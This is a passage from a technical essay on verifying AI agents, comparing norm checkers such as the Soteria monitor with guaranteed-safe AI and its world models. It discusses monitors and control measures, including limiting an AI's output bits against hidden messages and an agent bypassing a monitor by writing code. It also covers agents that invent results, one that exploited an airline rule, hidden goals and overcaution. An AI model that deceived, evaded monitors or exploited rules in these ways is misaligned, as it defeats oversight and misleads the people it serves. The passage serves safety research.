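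*Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, a 2016 paper, defines a similar boundary for an agent that takes turns with its environment. In each cycle, the agent acts and then receives an observation, called a percept. A "deontology" sorts the possible histories into good ones and the rest. A deontology is consequence-independent if the final percept, which arrives after the agent's last action, doesn't affect whether the history is good. The status-check norm meets this definition because the agent has either checked or not checked by the time it cancels, but the norm about stranded passengers doesn't meet it.

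The paper also proves a limit that applies to every kind of norm. For any non-trivial deontology that always leaves the agent a good action, no algorithm can determine, for every possible agent, whether it always chooses good actions. So although conduct norms remove most of the need for a world model, an arbitrary program remains hard to analyse. Soteria avoids this limit by proving theorems only about loop-free plans and using its monitor to check the language model.

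### Where norm checkers keep their world model

Few papers on norm checking use the term "world model", but most of the systems contain one. In Soteria, the tools' postconditions play this role. Older planners use lists of action effects, as in a system for moving personal data between a company's servers that Hayashi, Mitsikas and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-agent Online Planning Architecture for Real-time Compliance*, designed. A planner proposes a sequence of transfers, and a legal checker tests each one against the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. Slightly simplified, the planner's rule for a transfer from server A to server B is

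requires: data at A, A connected to B, B active

effects: data at B, data no longer at A

The last effect is questionable, because sending a file over a network usually leaves the original in place. Suppose the law required a company to leave no personal data on a server outside the EU. A plan that moved the data through such a server would satisfy that norm in the model, even though a copy might remain on the real server.

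The legal checker also looks up in a database whether the data's owner has consented. *A New Planning Agent Architecture that Efficiently Integrates an Online Planner*, by Hayashi, Taheri and colleagues, describes a 2025 version of the design in which the checkers can either query the planner's beliefs or subscribe to the facts they need and keep their own copies. Subscription saves time because the planner can skip a new legal check after an action that changes none of those facts. But the planner updates its beliefs from the listed effects of each successful action, so if the list omits a legally relevant effect, the planner won't request a new check. Hayashi and colleagues recognise that the modules need consistent and current information, but their experiments measure only how efficiently the modules exchange it, not whether it is true.

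Adam and Eiter use an explicit transition system. Their function

R : S × A → P(S)

gives the set of states that may follow each state and action. In one example, an agent crosses a grid on which frogs hop about at random, and someone adds the norm "do not kill" after the agent's training. Stepping on a frog kills it. The checker looks a fixed number of steps ahead and asks whether any possible movement of the frogs could lead to a violation, rather than whether the agent might be lucky. This is a sound over-approximation as long as frogs move one square at a time. If a real frog can jump two squares, the proof no longer covers it.

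The checker therefore handles an outcome norm as a GS AI system would, with a model of what the environment may do next. The problem is manageable because the grid is small, but the norm is no easier to check than any other norm about consequences.

### Filling in the predicates

Even with a correct model of how actions change the world, the checker also needs the world's initial state. Establishing that state requires grounding, which means deciding whether a predicate such as "flown" is true of the case at hand. At the airline, software can read the value directly from an API. In other settings, a language model has to interpret text, or a vision model has to interpret an image.

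*FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model for interpretation and a solver for reasoning. The system reviews a transcript of an agent's actions. The language model breaks the user's request into small factual questions. Ordinary code reads the answers available in structured fields, such as prices and dates, and the language model answers the rest with "yes" or "no". Dafny and Z3 then combine the answers.

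In one example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800 and adds that, if they fly, the hotel booking must start on the day they arrive. The agent spends $750 on a flight that lands on 16 March and a hotel room from 15 March. The resulting constraints are

750 ≤ 800

flying ⇒ 15 March ≥ 16 March

The first is true and the second is false, so the system rejects the trip. A language model that judges the whole transcript at once can easily miss the one-day mismatch.

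Zhou and colleagues compared this method with asking the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, for one overall verdict. The table shows each method's percentage agreement with the reference labels, averaged over the seven agent models that produced the transcripts.

| Benchmark | What the judge must detect | One overall verdict | Facts combined by a solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | unsafe use of tools | 59.9 | 76.2 |
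| VitaBench | violations of a user's constraints | 66.2 | 74.8 |
| Deceivers | invented results | 65.4 | 93.7 |

The improvement is large, but the labels weaken the evidence. Zhou and colleagues describe them as majority votes among three frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.5. But according to an appendix, Claude Opus 4.5 alone produced the VitaBench labels, so the results on that benchmark partly measure the model's agreement with its own labels.

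In Deceivers, the researchers deliberately broke some of the agents' tools. They counted a run as deceptive if the agent then gave a substantive answer without admitting the failure. One of the formulas in FormalJudge is

tool error ∧ substantive answer ∧ ¬problem disclosed

This rule is almost the same as the one used to assign the labels, which helps explain the high score. The result is still a useful measure of grounding, because it suggests that the model usually gets such facts right when someone has chosen the right questions. Zhou and colleagues attribute most of the remaining errors to choosing the questions and extracting the answers, and the solver cannot correct mistakes in either step.

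The questions also concern the transcript, not the world outside it. FormalJudge can detect that an agent summarised a PDF it had failed to open. But if the PDF opened and contained false figures, every extracted fact could be correct and the summary would still mislead the user.

Images are harder. *ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) tested vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, on simulated tasks with coloured blocks and household objects. In one set-up, the model answers questions such as "Is the agent holding a bowl?" and a classical planner chooses the actions. The system uses these questions to check an action's preconditions beforehand and its effects afterwards, and replans if an answer is unexpected. In the other, the model chooses actions itself from the image.

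With the five best open-weight models, the planner solved 46% of the block tasks, compared with 9% when the model chose the actions. In the household tasks, the planner solved 5%, compared with 34% when the model chose the actions. GPT-5.2, included for reference, showed the same reversal. The cause was mostly grounding, the step in which the model judges what is true in the scene. The strongest models were almost perfect at judging whether one block was to the left of another. In the household tasks, they stayed below 90% on whether an object was open, within reach or next to something else, even though the simulator supplied the facts that the camera couldn't see.

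A single household episode can require 120 such judgements, and one wrong answer can make the planner's model of the room inaccurate. If errors were independent and each answer were 99% reliable, all 120 would be right only about 30% of the time. With 99.9% reliability, they would all be right about 89% of the time.

These scores measure completed tasks, not obedience to norms, and the simulator blocked impossible actions. The direction of an error matters more for a norm checker. A wrong "no" to "Is the path clear?" leaves a robot standing still, but a wrong "yes" lets it drive into someone even though it has a valid proof that it may proceed.

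### Action models written by language models

People wrote or corrected the contracts that Soteria uses. A checker for thousands of tools would be much cheaper to build if a language model could write the contracts. Researchers test this ability with PDDL, a planning language that specifies each action's preconditions and effects, much as a contract does for a tool.

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Text2World*, gave 16 language models descriptions of 101 planning domains and compared the resulting action models with human-written ones. They left preconditions and effects out of the descriptions so that each model had to infer them. DeepSeek-R1 did best without worked examples, with F1 scores of 57.6% on preconditions and 58.8% on effects. These rose to 65.0% and 67.3% after three chances to correct syntax errors. With two worked examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 71.3% and 73.4% after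 corrections.

Most of the errors in meaning that Hu and colleagues examined were omissions, which are the worst kind for a verifier. Suppose that cancelling the outbound flight also cancels the return flight, but the action model doesn't list this effect. The model is then not a sound over-approximation, and the verifier will approve a plan that relies on the return flight.

Asking a language model to find such gaps is also risky. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human annotators looked for errors in the same action models, they agreed only slightly more than chance would predict (kappa = 0.10, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

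The models in that study are now old, and stronger ones would probably do better, especially with documentation that states the preconditions outright, but the problem seems to persist in later results. *Agent2World* (late 2025), which used the same benchmark, found that automatic validators greatly improved the syntax of generated models but that their meaning was still of limited use without broader knowledge of the domain. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026) tested whether language models could repair faulty action models with the help of example runs. GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from 2025, made perfect repairs in two domains, Floortile and Slitherlink, but had an F1 score of only 8% in another. The larger GPT-OSS 120B produced invalid output for both Floortile and Slitherlink.

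Goals seem to be easier. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026), the best of six models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave a correct response 96% of the time. This score isn't directly comparable with those in Text2World, because an expert reviewed each answer to an expressible goal that didn't match a reference exactly, whereas Text2World compared the parts of each action model with one reference version. One would still expect goals to be easier, because a goal describes one desired situation, often in the user's own words, while an action model has to include every relevant change an action makes, whether or not anybody mentioned it.

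### Verifying a choice relative to beliefs

An older line of research accepts that a verifier can't confirm that an agent's beliefs about the world are correct, and instead verifies what the agent does given those beliefs. In *Verifying autonomous systems* (2013), Fisher, Dennis and Webster called for ways to certify driverless cars, unmanned aircraft and other systems that make their own decisions. They put the decisions in a separate program with explicit beliefs and goals, which a model checker could analyse.

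Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, applied the approach to a robot with a "consequence engine", which predicts the likely outcome of each available action. The robot then uses safety and ethical rules to select an action. The researchers verified the selection and took the predictions as given.

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, studied what an autonomous system should do when it may have to break a rule. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes their system, ETHAN, and its use with unmanned aircraft. A planner proposes several plans and labels each with the principles it would violate, for example by causing a collision or breaking the Rules of the Air. An ethical policy for the situation ranks the plans by their labels. With a subscript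 *B* for "according to the agent's beliefs", the property that the researchers verified is roughly

chosen(p) ∧ violates_B(p) ⇒ every other available plan is worse_B than p

So the aircraft breaks a rule only when its planner rates every alternative as worse. Suppose the planner labels an emergency landing in a field as free of collisions, but there are people in the field. The theorem still holds if the aircraft lands there.

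This narrower claim has advantages. The verifier needs no model of wind or air traffic, because it can work through the possible combinations of labels. It can also handle norms about outcomes, which a checker that looks only at conduct can't express. After an accident, investigators can use the recorded labels to tell whether the aircraft chose badly or had bad information.

The claim gives no assurance about the outcome. It also doesn't require the predictions to be accurate, so a planner that never predicts a collision would pass as easily as an accurate one. An operator who relied on the theorem would need separate evidence of how often the labels are right.

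This approach is harder to use with language models than in ETHAN, where a belief is an entry in a program that anyone can read. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring that a chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, which would avoid the need to model the advice's effects. But this would require a reliable way to extract the chatbot's beliefs, which is difficult with a black-box model.

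Soteria's formulas use recorded tool results where ETHAN uses beliefs. This solves the extraction problem, because the results are in the log, but they can differ from what the agent believes. Suppose a customer writes, "I've just landed, please cancel the ticket", and the flown-status tool still returns "not flown". The agent has read good evidence that the passenger has flown, but the flown-status formula allows the cancellation because it depends only on the tool result. A norm about beliefs would forbid the cancellation, if anyone could establish what the agent believes.

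### Whether conduct norms avoid the problem

The argument that norm checkers should keep to conduct norms and leave modelling the world to GS AI mostly holds for proofs. Proving that an agent checks before it cancels requires an accurate log and a complete list of the tools that can cancel, both of which software engineers can inspect. It doesn't require a model of how passengers or the weather behave.

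But an airline requires status checks only because somebody predicted that agents who check will rarely cancel tickets that passengers have already used. This kind of prediction is easier to see if we turn the norm about stranded passengers into one about conduct. The airline might tell its agent never to book an evening connection of less than 90 minutes. A checker can enforce this by comparing two scheduled times, so the proof needs no assumptions about fog.

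The prediction is now built into the number 90, which an analyst may have chosen by looking at how late flights usually arrive and how long people take to change planes. If the airport then moves its security checks and transfers take longer, more passengers will miss their connections. Every booking will still follow the rule, so the monitor will report no violations. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that any strategy for safe AI depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model only makes them explicit. The 90-minute rule depends on an assumption about transfer times that the formula doesn't state.

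Moving the prediction to the rule's author still has benefits. The analyst can study thousands of past connections, while the agent has a few seconds to deal with one customer. The airline can also count missed connections every month and change the required connection time, and it is clear who is responsible for the choice. But a fixed rule ignores what the agent could find out about a particular evening, so it forbids an 80-minute connection in perfect weather and allows a 90-minute one in a snowstorm.

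Whoever writes a rule also has to predict how agents will respond to it. An airline that lets customers cancel business-class bookings probably assumes they chose business class because they wanted to fly in it. That assumption failed when an agent upgraded a booking in order to cancel it. A rule that worked for years with human staff may therefore fail with an AI agent, even though the airline and its passengers haven't changed.

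GS AI can likewise leave prediction to the people who write the rules. A verifier can enforce the rule against synthesising DNA for cell-entry proteins without simulating an infection, because biologists made the necessary prediction when they chose cell entry as the criterion. They could do this because they already knew a good deal about how viruses infect people. For a new kind of AI system that acts in many different settings, there may be no comparable experience to base a rule on.

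## Whether an imperfect world model can support a guarantee

When people have too little experience to write good rules for an AI system, GS AI would use an explicit world model to predict what each action will do. Any such model will be wrong somewhere. Some critics conclude that guarantees based on it are worth little, and supporters of GS AI have replied with several techniques for drawing reliable conclusions from unreliable models. Norm checkers use models too, so the same objections may apply to them, though often with less force.

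### Proofs about symbols

Andrew Dickson, who published a critique of GS AI in 2024, points out that a proof establishes facts about symbols and rules, but nobody has a complete set of rules for the physical world. Dickson's example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to the surface of Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal tool to prove that the onboard software would not fail because of bugs in its own code, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate Dickson cites, software accounts for only a fifth of the risk.

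Even proofs about computers rely on assumptions about physics. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a hypothetical proof that no program can change a certain memory cell, based on the circuit diagram and the theoretical behaviour of transistors. On some real chips, however, an attack called Rowhammer can change such a cell by accessing its neighbours very rapidly.

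Supporters of GS AI accept that their guarantees are relative to a model. They reply that a sound over-approximation still supports conclusions about the world. Let *W* be the set of runs that can really happen and *M* the set of runs the model allows. If

W ⊆ M, and every run in M satisfies P

then every run in *W* satisfies *P*. In Ammann's example, a model states only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. That is imprecise, but it is enough if the equipment fails at 60.

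Modellers can establish W ⊆ M one step at a time. Write x → x′ for a step the world can take and a → a′ for a step in the model. The model is a sound abstraction if

a describes x, and x → x′ ⇒ there is an a′ such that a → a′ and a′ describes x′

For every step the real system can take, the model has a matching step. If the model also covers the starting state, matching one step after another gives every real run a counterpart in the model. Dalrymple and colleagues use a probabilistic version of this definition.

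Dickson's objection limits every guarantee GS AI makes about physical outcomes, because W ⊆ M is a claim about the world that a single unforeseen event can refute. The objection hardly affects a norm checker that enforces conduct norms, because a tool call is text and the monitor reads the same text that the software will execute. It applies again to state norms, because a database entry such as "not flown" represents a fact about a passenger and could be wrong.

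### Threats too complex to model

Dickson also argues that the most serious threats are too complex to model. To predict exactly how a new virus will affect someone, one would have to simulate the virus and the body together for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell, of two billion atoms, for 20 minutes of simulated time, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Misinformation from a chatbot may be even harder to model. The reader might post an answer online, put it in a speech or email it to a stranger, so the modeller doesn't know whose minds to include.

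Ammann replies that modellers can choose a convenient level of description. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in simulation, where the hardest part to model was the contact between the ball and the bat's soft rubber. Ammann says an approximation with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. But a robot can misjudge some shots and still win, whereas a single shot outside *M* breaks a guarantee. Ammann acknowledges that the approximation has no certified error bound and suggests monitoring it for deviations.

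Nondeterminism, the listing of possible behaviours without probabilities, spares modellers from predicting what people will do. If *B* is the set of things a passenger might do between two flights, the airline's 5% limit becomes

for every b in B: P(stranded | b) < 0.05

The passenger might walk straight to the gate, stop for a meal or go to the wrong terminal. Each possibility added to *B* makes it harder for a booking to pass. No evening connection passes if *B* includes a passenger who falls asleep in the lounge until midnight, but leaving that passenger out means the guarantee doesn't cover them.

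The dispute is largely about whether *B* can be wide enough to be sound and still narrow enough to allow anything useful. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library and criticised GS AI in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, has called the claim that it can "risible". Ammann thinks it is feasible in domains that scientists understand well and that chaotic dynamics don't dominate, such as power grids and supply chains. For example, the combined demand of a million households is fairly predictable even though the demand of any single household is not.

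Ammann doesn't recommend GS AI for chatbots or for other problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Hatfield-Dodds replied that supporters exclude natural language when they argue that GS AI is feasible, but appeal to the need for rigorous guarantees about current or near-future AI when they argue that it is important. Hatfield-Dodds added that different people often make the two arguments. The complaint is still a fair criticism of the overall case, since so much current AI works through language, but it doesn't count against a proof about a power-grid controller.

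Ammann also wants GS AI to contain systems that could manipulate people, and another critic asked how anyone would over-approximate human psychology. In some cases nobody would have to. Suppose the verifier releases a solution only with a proof that it is correct and that no other solution is. The AI can then give that answer or decline, which is a choice between two options and conveys at most one bit of information. If the verifier accepts any of *k* solutions, the limit is

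log₂(k + 1) bits

This leaves little room for a hidden message or persuasion, but it works only for tasks with a formal definition of a correct answer. It doesn't help with a customer-service agent, whose job is to write to people.

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply more generally that an AI that threatened humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so if such an AI is possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. This is less convincing than their other replies. A verifier needs a model that covers whatever the AI might do, but an attacker needs only one working plan and can keep to the parts of the world it predicts best. The AI's knowledge might also exist only in a form that nobody can inspect.

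Complexity is a serious limit on GS AI, and its supporters partly accept this by narrowing its scope. A norm checker for an airline avoids most of the difficulty because it has to model only about thirteen tools. But a norm such as "do not mislead the customer" would raise the same problem as a chatbot that spreads misinformation.

### Data nobody can collect

Even a perfect world model would need initial conditions, and Dickson argues that nobody can measure them in enough detail. In 2024, researchers at Google finished mapping a fragment of human brain about a millionth the size of the whole. The mapping produced 1.4 petabytes of data and needed human proofreading. Dickson complains that Dalrymple and colleagues mention initial conditions only in a footnote.

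That footnote recommends inferring the starting state from data, with a conservative allowance for uncertainty. If S₀ contains every starting state that fits the measurements, the verifier must show that

for every s₀ in S₀: every run from s₀ satisfies P

How useful this is depends on how quickly similar runs diverge. If the uncertainty doubles at each step, a one-millimetre error grows to about a metre after 10 steps and a kilometre after 20. In a heating system with a working thermostat, the uncertainty shrinks, and the starting temperature soon stops mattering. Dickson's objection is therefore strong for chaotic systems over long periods and weak for stable ones. A GS AI project on a power grid would also have sensors and well-studied equations.

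Soteria's proofs about plans need no initial data, because they cover every reservation that the tool contracts allow. Its monitor needs only the results of a few tool calls. Those results can be wrong, for example when a database is out of date, but the airline can usually find the correct value in another record.

### Short horizons and a backup controller

Uncertainty has less time to grow if the verifier looks only a short way ahead. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or go into a safe mode. A backup controller also shortens the horizon, as in the black-box simplex architecture that Ammann describes. If *R* is the set of states from which the backup can recover, the AI controller may act only if

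every state that the model allows next is in R

If this holds at each step, the system never leaves *R*, even though the verifier looks only about two steps ahead. Someone still has to prove that the backup works from every state in *R*, possibly for a long period. That should be easier than proving the same about the AI, because engineers can keep the backup simple and leave it unchanged when they replace the AI.

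A runtime monitor can switch to the backup when observations don't match the model. This helps if the mismatch shows up while recovery is still possible, as it might when the voltage on a grid starts to drift, but not once a laboratory has posted a dangerous virus to a customer. Hatfield-Dodds strongly favours monitoring but says it would be pointless if people really believed they had a guarantee. That is a good argument against the word "guarantee", but a weaker one against the design, because the monitor tests the assumption the proof depends on.

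Norm checkers already use very short horizons; Soteria's monitor, for example, judges each call separately. Their usual backup is a human employee, which may be good enough for a disputed refund, even though nobody has proved that the employee will fix the problem.

### How model errors add up

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound on how much an unreliable model weakens a proof. Suppose a policy provably satisfies the specification for *n* steps in the model. Let Aᵢ mean that the model is right about step *i*, and suppose that whenever it has been right so far, the probability that it is wrong about the next step is at most ε. Then

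P(A₁ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ) = P(A₁) · P(A₂ | A₁) · … · P(Aₙ | A₁ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ₋₁) ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ

The proof holds for the real system whenever the model is right at every step, so the system meets the specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The errors don't have to be independent, because each factor takes the earlier steps into account. The table gives the bound as a percentage.

| Error per step (ε) | 10 steps | 50 steps | 1,000 steps |
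|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99.0 | 95.1 | 36.8 |
| 0.0001 | 99.9 | 99.5 | 90.5 |
| 0.00001 | 99.99 | 99.95 | 99.0 |

The bound is pessimistic because many model errors do no harm. A flight can land later than the model allows without anyone missing a connection. But a strong guarantee based on the bound requires a very accurate model. Dalrymple's example of a tolerable risk was one in ten thousand. To keep the risk from model error that low over 50 steps, ε would have to be about two in a million.

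Dalrymple and colleagues don't explain how to find ε. One could test the model, and if it made no errors in *N* independent trials, the upper 95% confidence limit on ε would be about 3/N. Showing that ε is below 0.001 would take 3,000 error-free trials, and showing that it is below two in a million would take 1.5 million. The estimate would hold only while conditions resembled those in the tests. Dalrymple and colleagues make this criticism of empirical safety testing, and it applies equally to tests of their own world models. A capable planner adds to the difficulty because it searches for plans that look good in the model, so it may favour situations in which the model predicts better outcomes than would actually occur.

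Recent work on evaluating world models hasn't settled the question. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone can't establish safety, since errors in observation, memory or feedback can also lead to unsafe decisions. When a language model writes the world model, there may be no correct reference model to measure accuracy against, but *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) notes that existing metrics often assume one. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that a few hard goals can make a uniform guarantee over a large range of goals meaningless. It offers a narrower assurance by describing how to identify the transitions for which an agent's implied model is accurate. An operator might then allow only plans that keep to those transitions.

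For a norm checker, *n* is small because a cancellation takes only a few tool calls. But ε is a misleading measure of errors in tool contracts, because those errors are systematic. A contract that omits the loss of the return flight is wrong about every return booking. Such errors are at least easy to reproduce, so engineers can look for them by running the tool on a copy of the database.

### A bound on harm when nobody knows the right model

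Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, derive a bound that doesn't require an estimate of ε. They consider a set of theories about the world, one of which is correct, though nobody knows which. Following the majority of theories could mean missing a danger that the correct one predicts. Acting on the highest estimate of harm avoids this, but it lets a single implausible theory block every action. They therefore use the highest estimate among theories that are still plausible.

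Each theory τ starts with a prior probability P(τ), which becomes a posterior probability P(τ | D) after the data *D*. Rank the theories from most to least probable. Keep a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it, and call the resulting set *K*. Let τ* be the true theory. If α < δ · P(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every action *x*,

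P(harm | x, τ*, D) ≤ max of P(harm | x, τ, D) over all τ in K

The proof uses the fact that 1 / P(τ* | D) does not rise on average as data arrive. The probability that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is therefore at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ · P(τ*), which is greater than α. The combined posterior in the ranking can't exceed 1, so the true theory stays in *K*, and the maximum over *K* is at least as high as the true theory's estimate.

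Suppose the airline has three theories about an evening connection.

| Theory | Posterior | Chance that the passenger is stranded |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers run normally | 70% | 1% |
| Transfers are often slow | 25% | 4% |
| The last flight is unreliable | 5% | 30% |

The posterior-weighted average is 3.2%, under the airline's limit of 5%. With α = 0.1, *K* contains the top two theories, and the booking passes at 4%. With α = 0.04, *K* also contains the third, and the guardrail rejects the booking at 30%.

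The theorem assumes that the true theory is in the set and has a prior above zero. Nobody knows that prior, so nobody can confirm that α is small enough. The prior may be tiny in a rich set of theories. If it is one in a million and δ is 5%, α must be below 0.00000005, and *K* may include theories that the data have almost ruled out. For independent samples from a fixed distribution, Bengio and colleagues prove a simpler bound that doesn't involve α, but it holds only after an unspecified amount of data.

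They tested the guardrails on a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten options. The rewards depend on a hidden list of ten binary digits, and a reward above a threshold causes an explosion that ends the episode. The agent begins by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely, so the true list is always among those it considers. When α was close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, and the agent rarely exploded but earned little. When α was close to 1, explosions were frequent. In between, the guardrail performed much like a simple average over the theories. To satisfy the theorem with δ at 5%, α would have to be below about 0.00005, which is close enough to 0 that the agent would earn little, even in a toy world that met the theorem's main assumption.

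Bengio and colleagues list overcaution among six open problems and suggest that a mentor could help by demonstrating harmless behaviour. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) develops a related idea, with a Bayesian agent that returns control to a trusted mentor when uncertainty makes it risky to optimise. The paper proves that the agent's average shortfall compared with the best mentor tends to zero, and that its own policy won't trigger any given simple event before a mentor does. Finding a version that a computer can run remains future work.

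Another of the six problems is that a neural network would have to estimate the probabilities and might get them dangerously wrong. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) consider the case where the network has developed hidden goals. They prove, under stated assumptions, that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor if it never rewards predictions for their consequences. Their result is relative to the Bayesian posterior rather than the true world, and it does not cover harm from honest mistakes caused by missing data. LawZero, the organisation behind the work, describes it as a formal case that rests on assumptions and gives no absolute guarantee.

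For GS AI, the Bayesian approach removes the need to pick one correct model, but someone still has to ensure that the candidates include a correct one. Norm checkers seldom need this approach, though it could help when records are unreliable. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues discuss one theory that predicts harm and another that predicts recorded harm. As long as harm is recorded correctly, data can't distinguish the two theories, so a cautious guardrail keeps both. An airline could likewise allow for the possibility that a passenger has flown and the record is out of date, though this would delay some valid cancellations until it had a second source.

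### DNA synthesis and the price of caution

Overcaution is also central to a dispute about machines that make DNA. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that such machines should come with a proof that they can't produce anything dangerous. Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean proving that each sequence is safe for humans, and said it would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since biologists don't know what much of the RNA in our bodies does. Omohundro answered that they had meant only a proof that the machine can't make any sequence outside a list approved by a biosafety board.

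| Rule for the machine | What the model must cover | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Make only approved sequences | how to compare a sequence with a list | blocks useful sequences that the board hasn't approved |
| Make no known pathogen | how to recognise each pathogen | allows new pathogens |
| Make nothing that helps a virus enter a human cell | how viral proteins interact with proteins on the cell's surface | blocks some gene therapies and misses toxins that act outside cells |
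| Make nothing that could harm a person | human biology and the ways people might use the product | needs a model that nobody has |

Dalrymple and colleagues give the rule about known pathogens as an easy early application. In the same paper, they also describe a more ambitious system, much closer to the last row, that would keep the risk of any harmful application below a set limit. Dickson's and Hatfield-Dodds's criticism applies strongly to that system but only weakly to a list. Ammann's rule about cell entry falls between the two. To block fewer useful sequences, Ammann would look for an antibody against each suspect protein and refuse synthesis only where none can work. This would also require a model of antibodies, and Ammann says the whole scheme is too hard for now.

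Omohundro's approved list is a conduct norm, and the board makes the predictions. The proof becomes easy because GS AI has turned into norm checking, but researchers must wait for the board whenever they design something new.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) shows that a filter that never misses a dangerous run must block some safe ones, even when everyone agrees on what is dangerous. An agent might run a harmless program and then, if that program ever finishes, a dangerous one. The agent is unsafe exactly when the harmless program finishes, and no algorithm can decide this for every program and input. With fixed limits on memory and running time, the question is decidable but PSPACE-complete, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case.

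This result applies to norm checkers whose agents can run code. A monitor can enforce "do not delete customer records" on a deletion tool by reading the call. If the agent has a terminal, it can write a program that deletes the records, and the monitor would have to predict what the program does. The monitor must then either forbid many harmless programs or restrict what any program can access.

### Whether GS AI has only moved the problem

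In the same talk, Hatfield-Dodds argues that GS AI hasn't solved the safety problem but has "just moved it around a bit". Developers must show that the world model matches reality instead of showing directly that an AI is safe. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer threat modelling, which means listing what might go wrong and examining why each item would or wouldn't be a problem.

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a good strategy for playing it, so a world model may be easier to check than the AI that acts in it. If so, checking the model instead of the AI can be progress. Developers can also reuse a model of a power grid for each new controller. Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally that every safety method makes assumptions about the world, which is true but doesn't show that all methods make equally risky ones. An operator who keeps AI away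 from the grid altogether still makes assumptions, but far fewer. Ammann claims only that GS AI may not need more assumptions, or more contentious ones, than the alternatives.

Developers can also combine threat modelling with proof. In Dalrymple and colleagues' example of an AI that translates software from one programming language to another, the world model includes a threat model of what an attacker can and can't do. A verifier can then check every combination of the attacker's moves, which people couldn't do by reading a list of threats. However, the proof doesn't cover any threat missing from the threat model.

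Hatfield-Dodds's objection is strongest when a GS AI specification covers harm by any route, because the world model is then at least as hard to check as the AI. For a norm checker, the world model is usually easier to check than the AI. For example, the contract for a cancellation tool is a few lines long, while the language model that calls the tool has billions of parameters.

### Safety in an open world

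Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, holds that nobody can prove safety in an open world, which he describes in *AI in Open Worlds* (2024) as having unknown failure modes and new categories and behaviours. Statistical methods can handle uncertainty about familiar kinds of events, but a system has to detect unfamiliar ones before it can be cautious about them. Dietterich thinks nobody can guarantee that a learned representation will always separate the new from the known.

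Using sets of models doesn't solve this problem. In the rebooking example, the verifier covered fog and clear weather without knowing the odds of either. If volcanic ash closes the airport, neither distribution applies, because the model has no state for an ash closure. Adding a state called "anything else", from which any outcome may follow, would raise the upper bound on the risk to 100% for every booking unless somebody limits the probability of reaching that state. That limit would be another ε that nobody knows how to measure. The Bayesian bound has the same gap, since it assumes that the true theory is in the set.

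Dietterich's objection therefore refutes any unconditional claim that GS AI makes a system safe in the real world, but it doesn't refute conditional claims. Dietterich suggested calling the field "provable safety modulo assumptions" and measuring progress by how far researchers can shrink the assumptions. *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (Dietterich, 2025) treats safety as continual redesign, in which people look for anomalies and near misses and change the system in response. This work can lapse when an organisation cuts its budget or loses experienced staff, and a proof about the original design won't show that the work has lapsed.

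A norm checker's world is partly closed. If the airline adds a new tool, the monitor can recognise that the tool has no contract and block it until somebody writes one. But it can't recognise a customer whose situation the policy's writers did not foresee, because the tools and their arguments look the same as usual.

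## Automated driving, where norms and a world model are verified together

Traffic law requires drivers to keep a safe distance and give way to others. An automated car often has to predict what other road users will do to obey these norms, so its verifier needs both a formal version of the rules and a model of the traffic. Engineers have already tried this combination in real cars, which makes driving a good test of both norm checking and GS AI.

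### A rulebook and a set of scenarios

Dalrymple and colleagues use driving to illustrate how the parts of GS AI could fit together. Their specification is a rulebook, a set of rules ordered by importance. A rule can be a temporal formula, a limit on a probability or a quantity to keep low. The world model is a set of driving scenarios that describe the road layout, the weather, the car's other components and the people and vehicles nearby. Experts write some parts of the model, and others are learned from data.

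The guarantee covers only these scenarios. If a runtime monitor detects that their assumptions no longer hold, a backup system takes over, with a smaller specification and weaker assumptions about the surroundings. In an unexpected snowstorm, for instance, the backup's goal might be only to stop without hitting anything, rather than to reach the destination.

The order of importance matters because a car can't always obey every rule. If a fallen tree blocks the lane, the only way past may be across a solid line. As with the airline's rule about unconfirmed cancellations, joining all the rules with "and" wouldn't help the car choose the least bad option. *ScenicRules*, a benchmark for automated driving, solves this by giving each rule a weight and adding up the weights of the broken rules. In an example from *ScenicRules* (2026), a car that has a collision and also leaves too little clearance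 on its right scores

2³ + 2⁰ = 9

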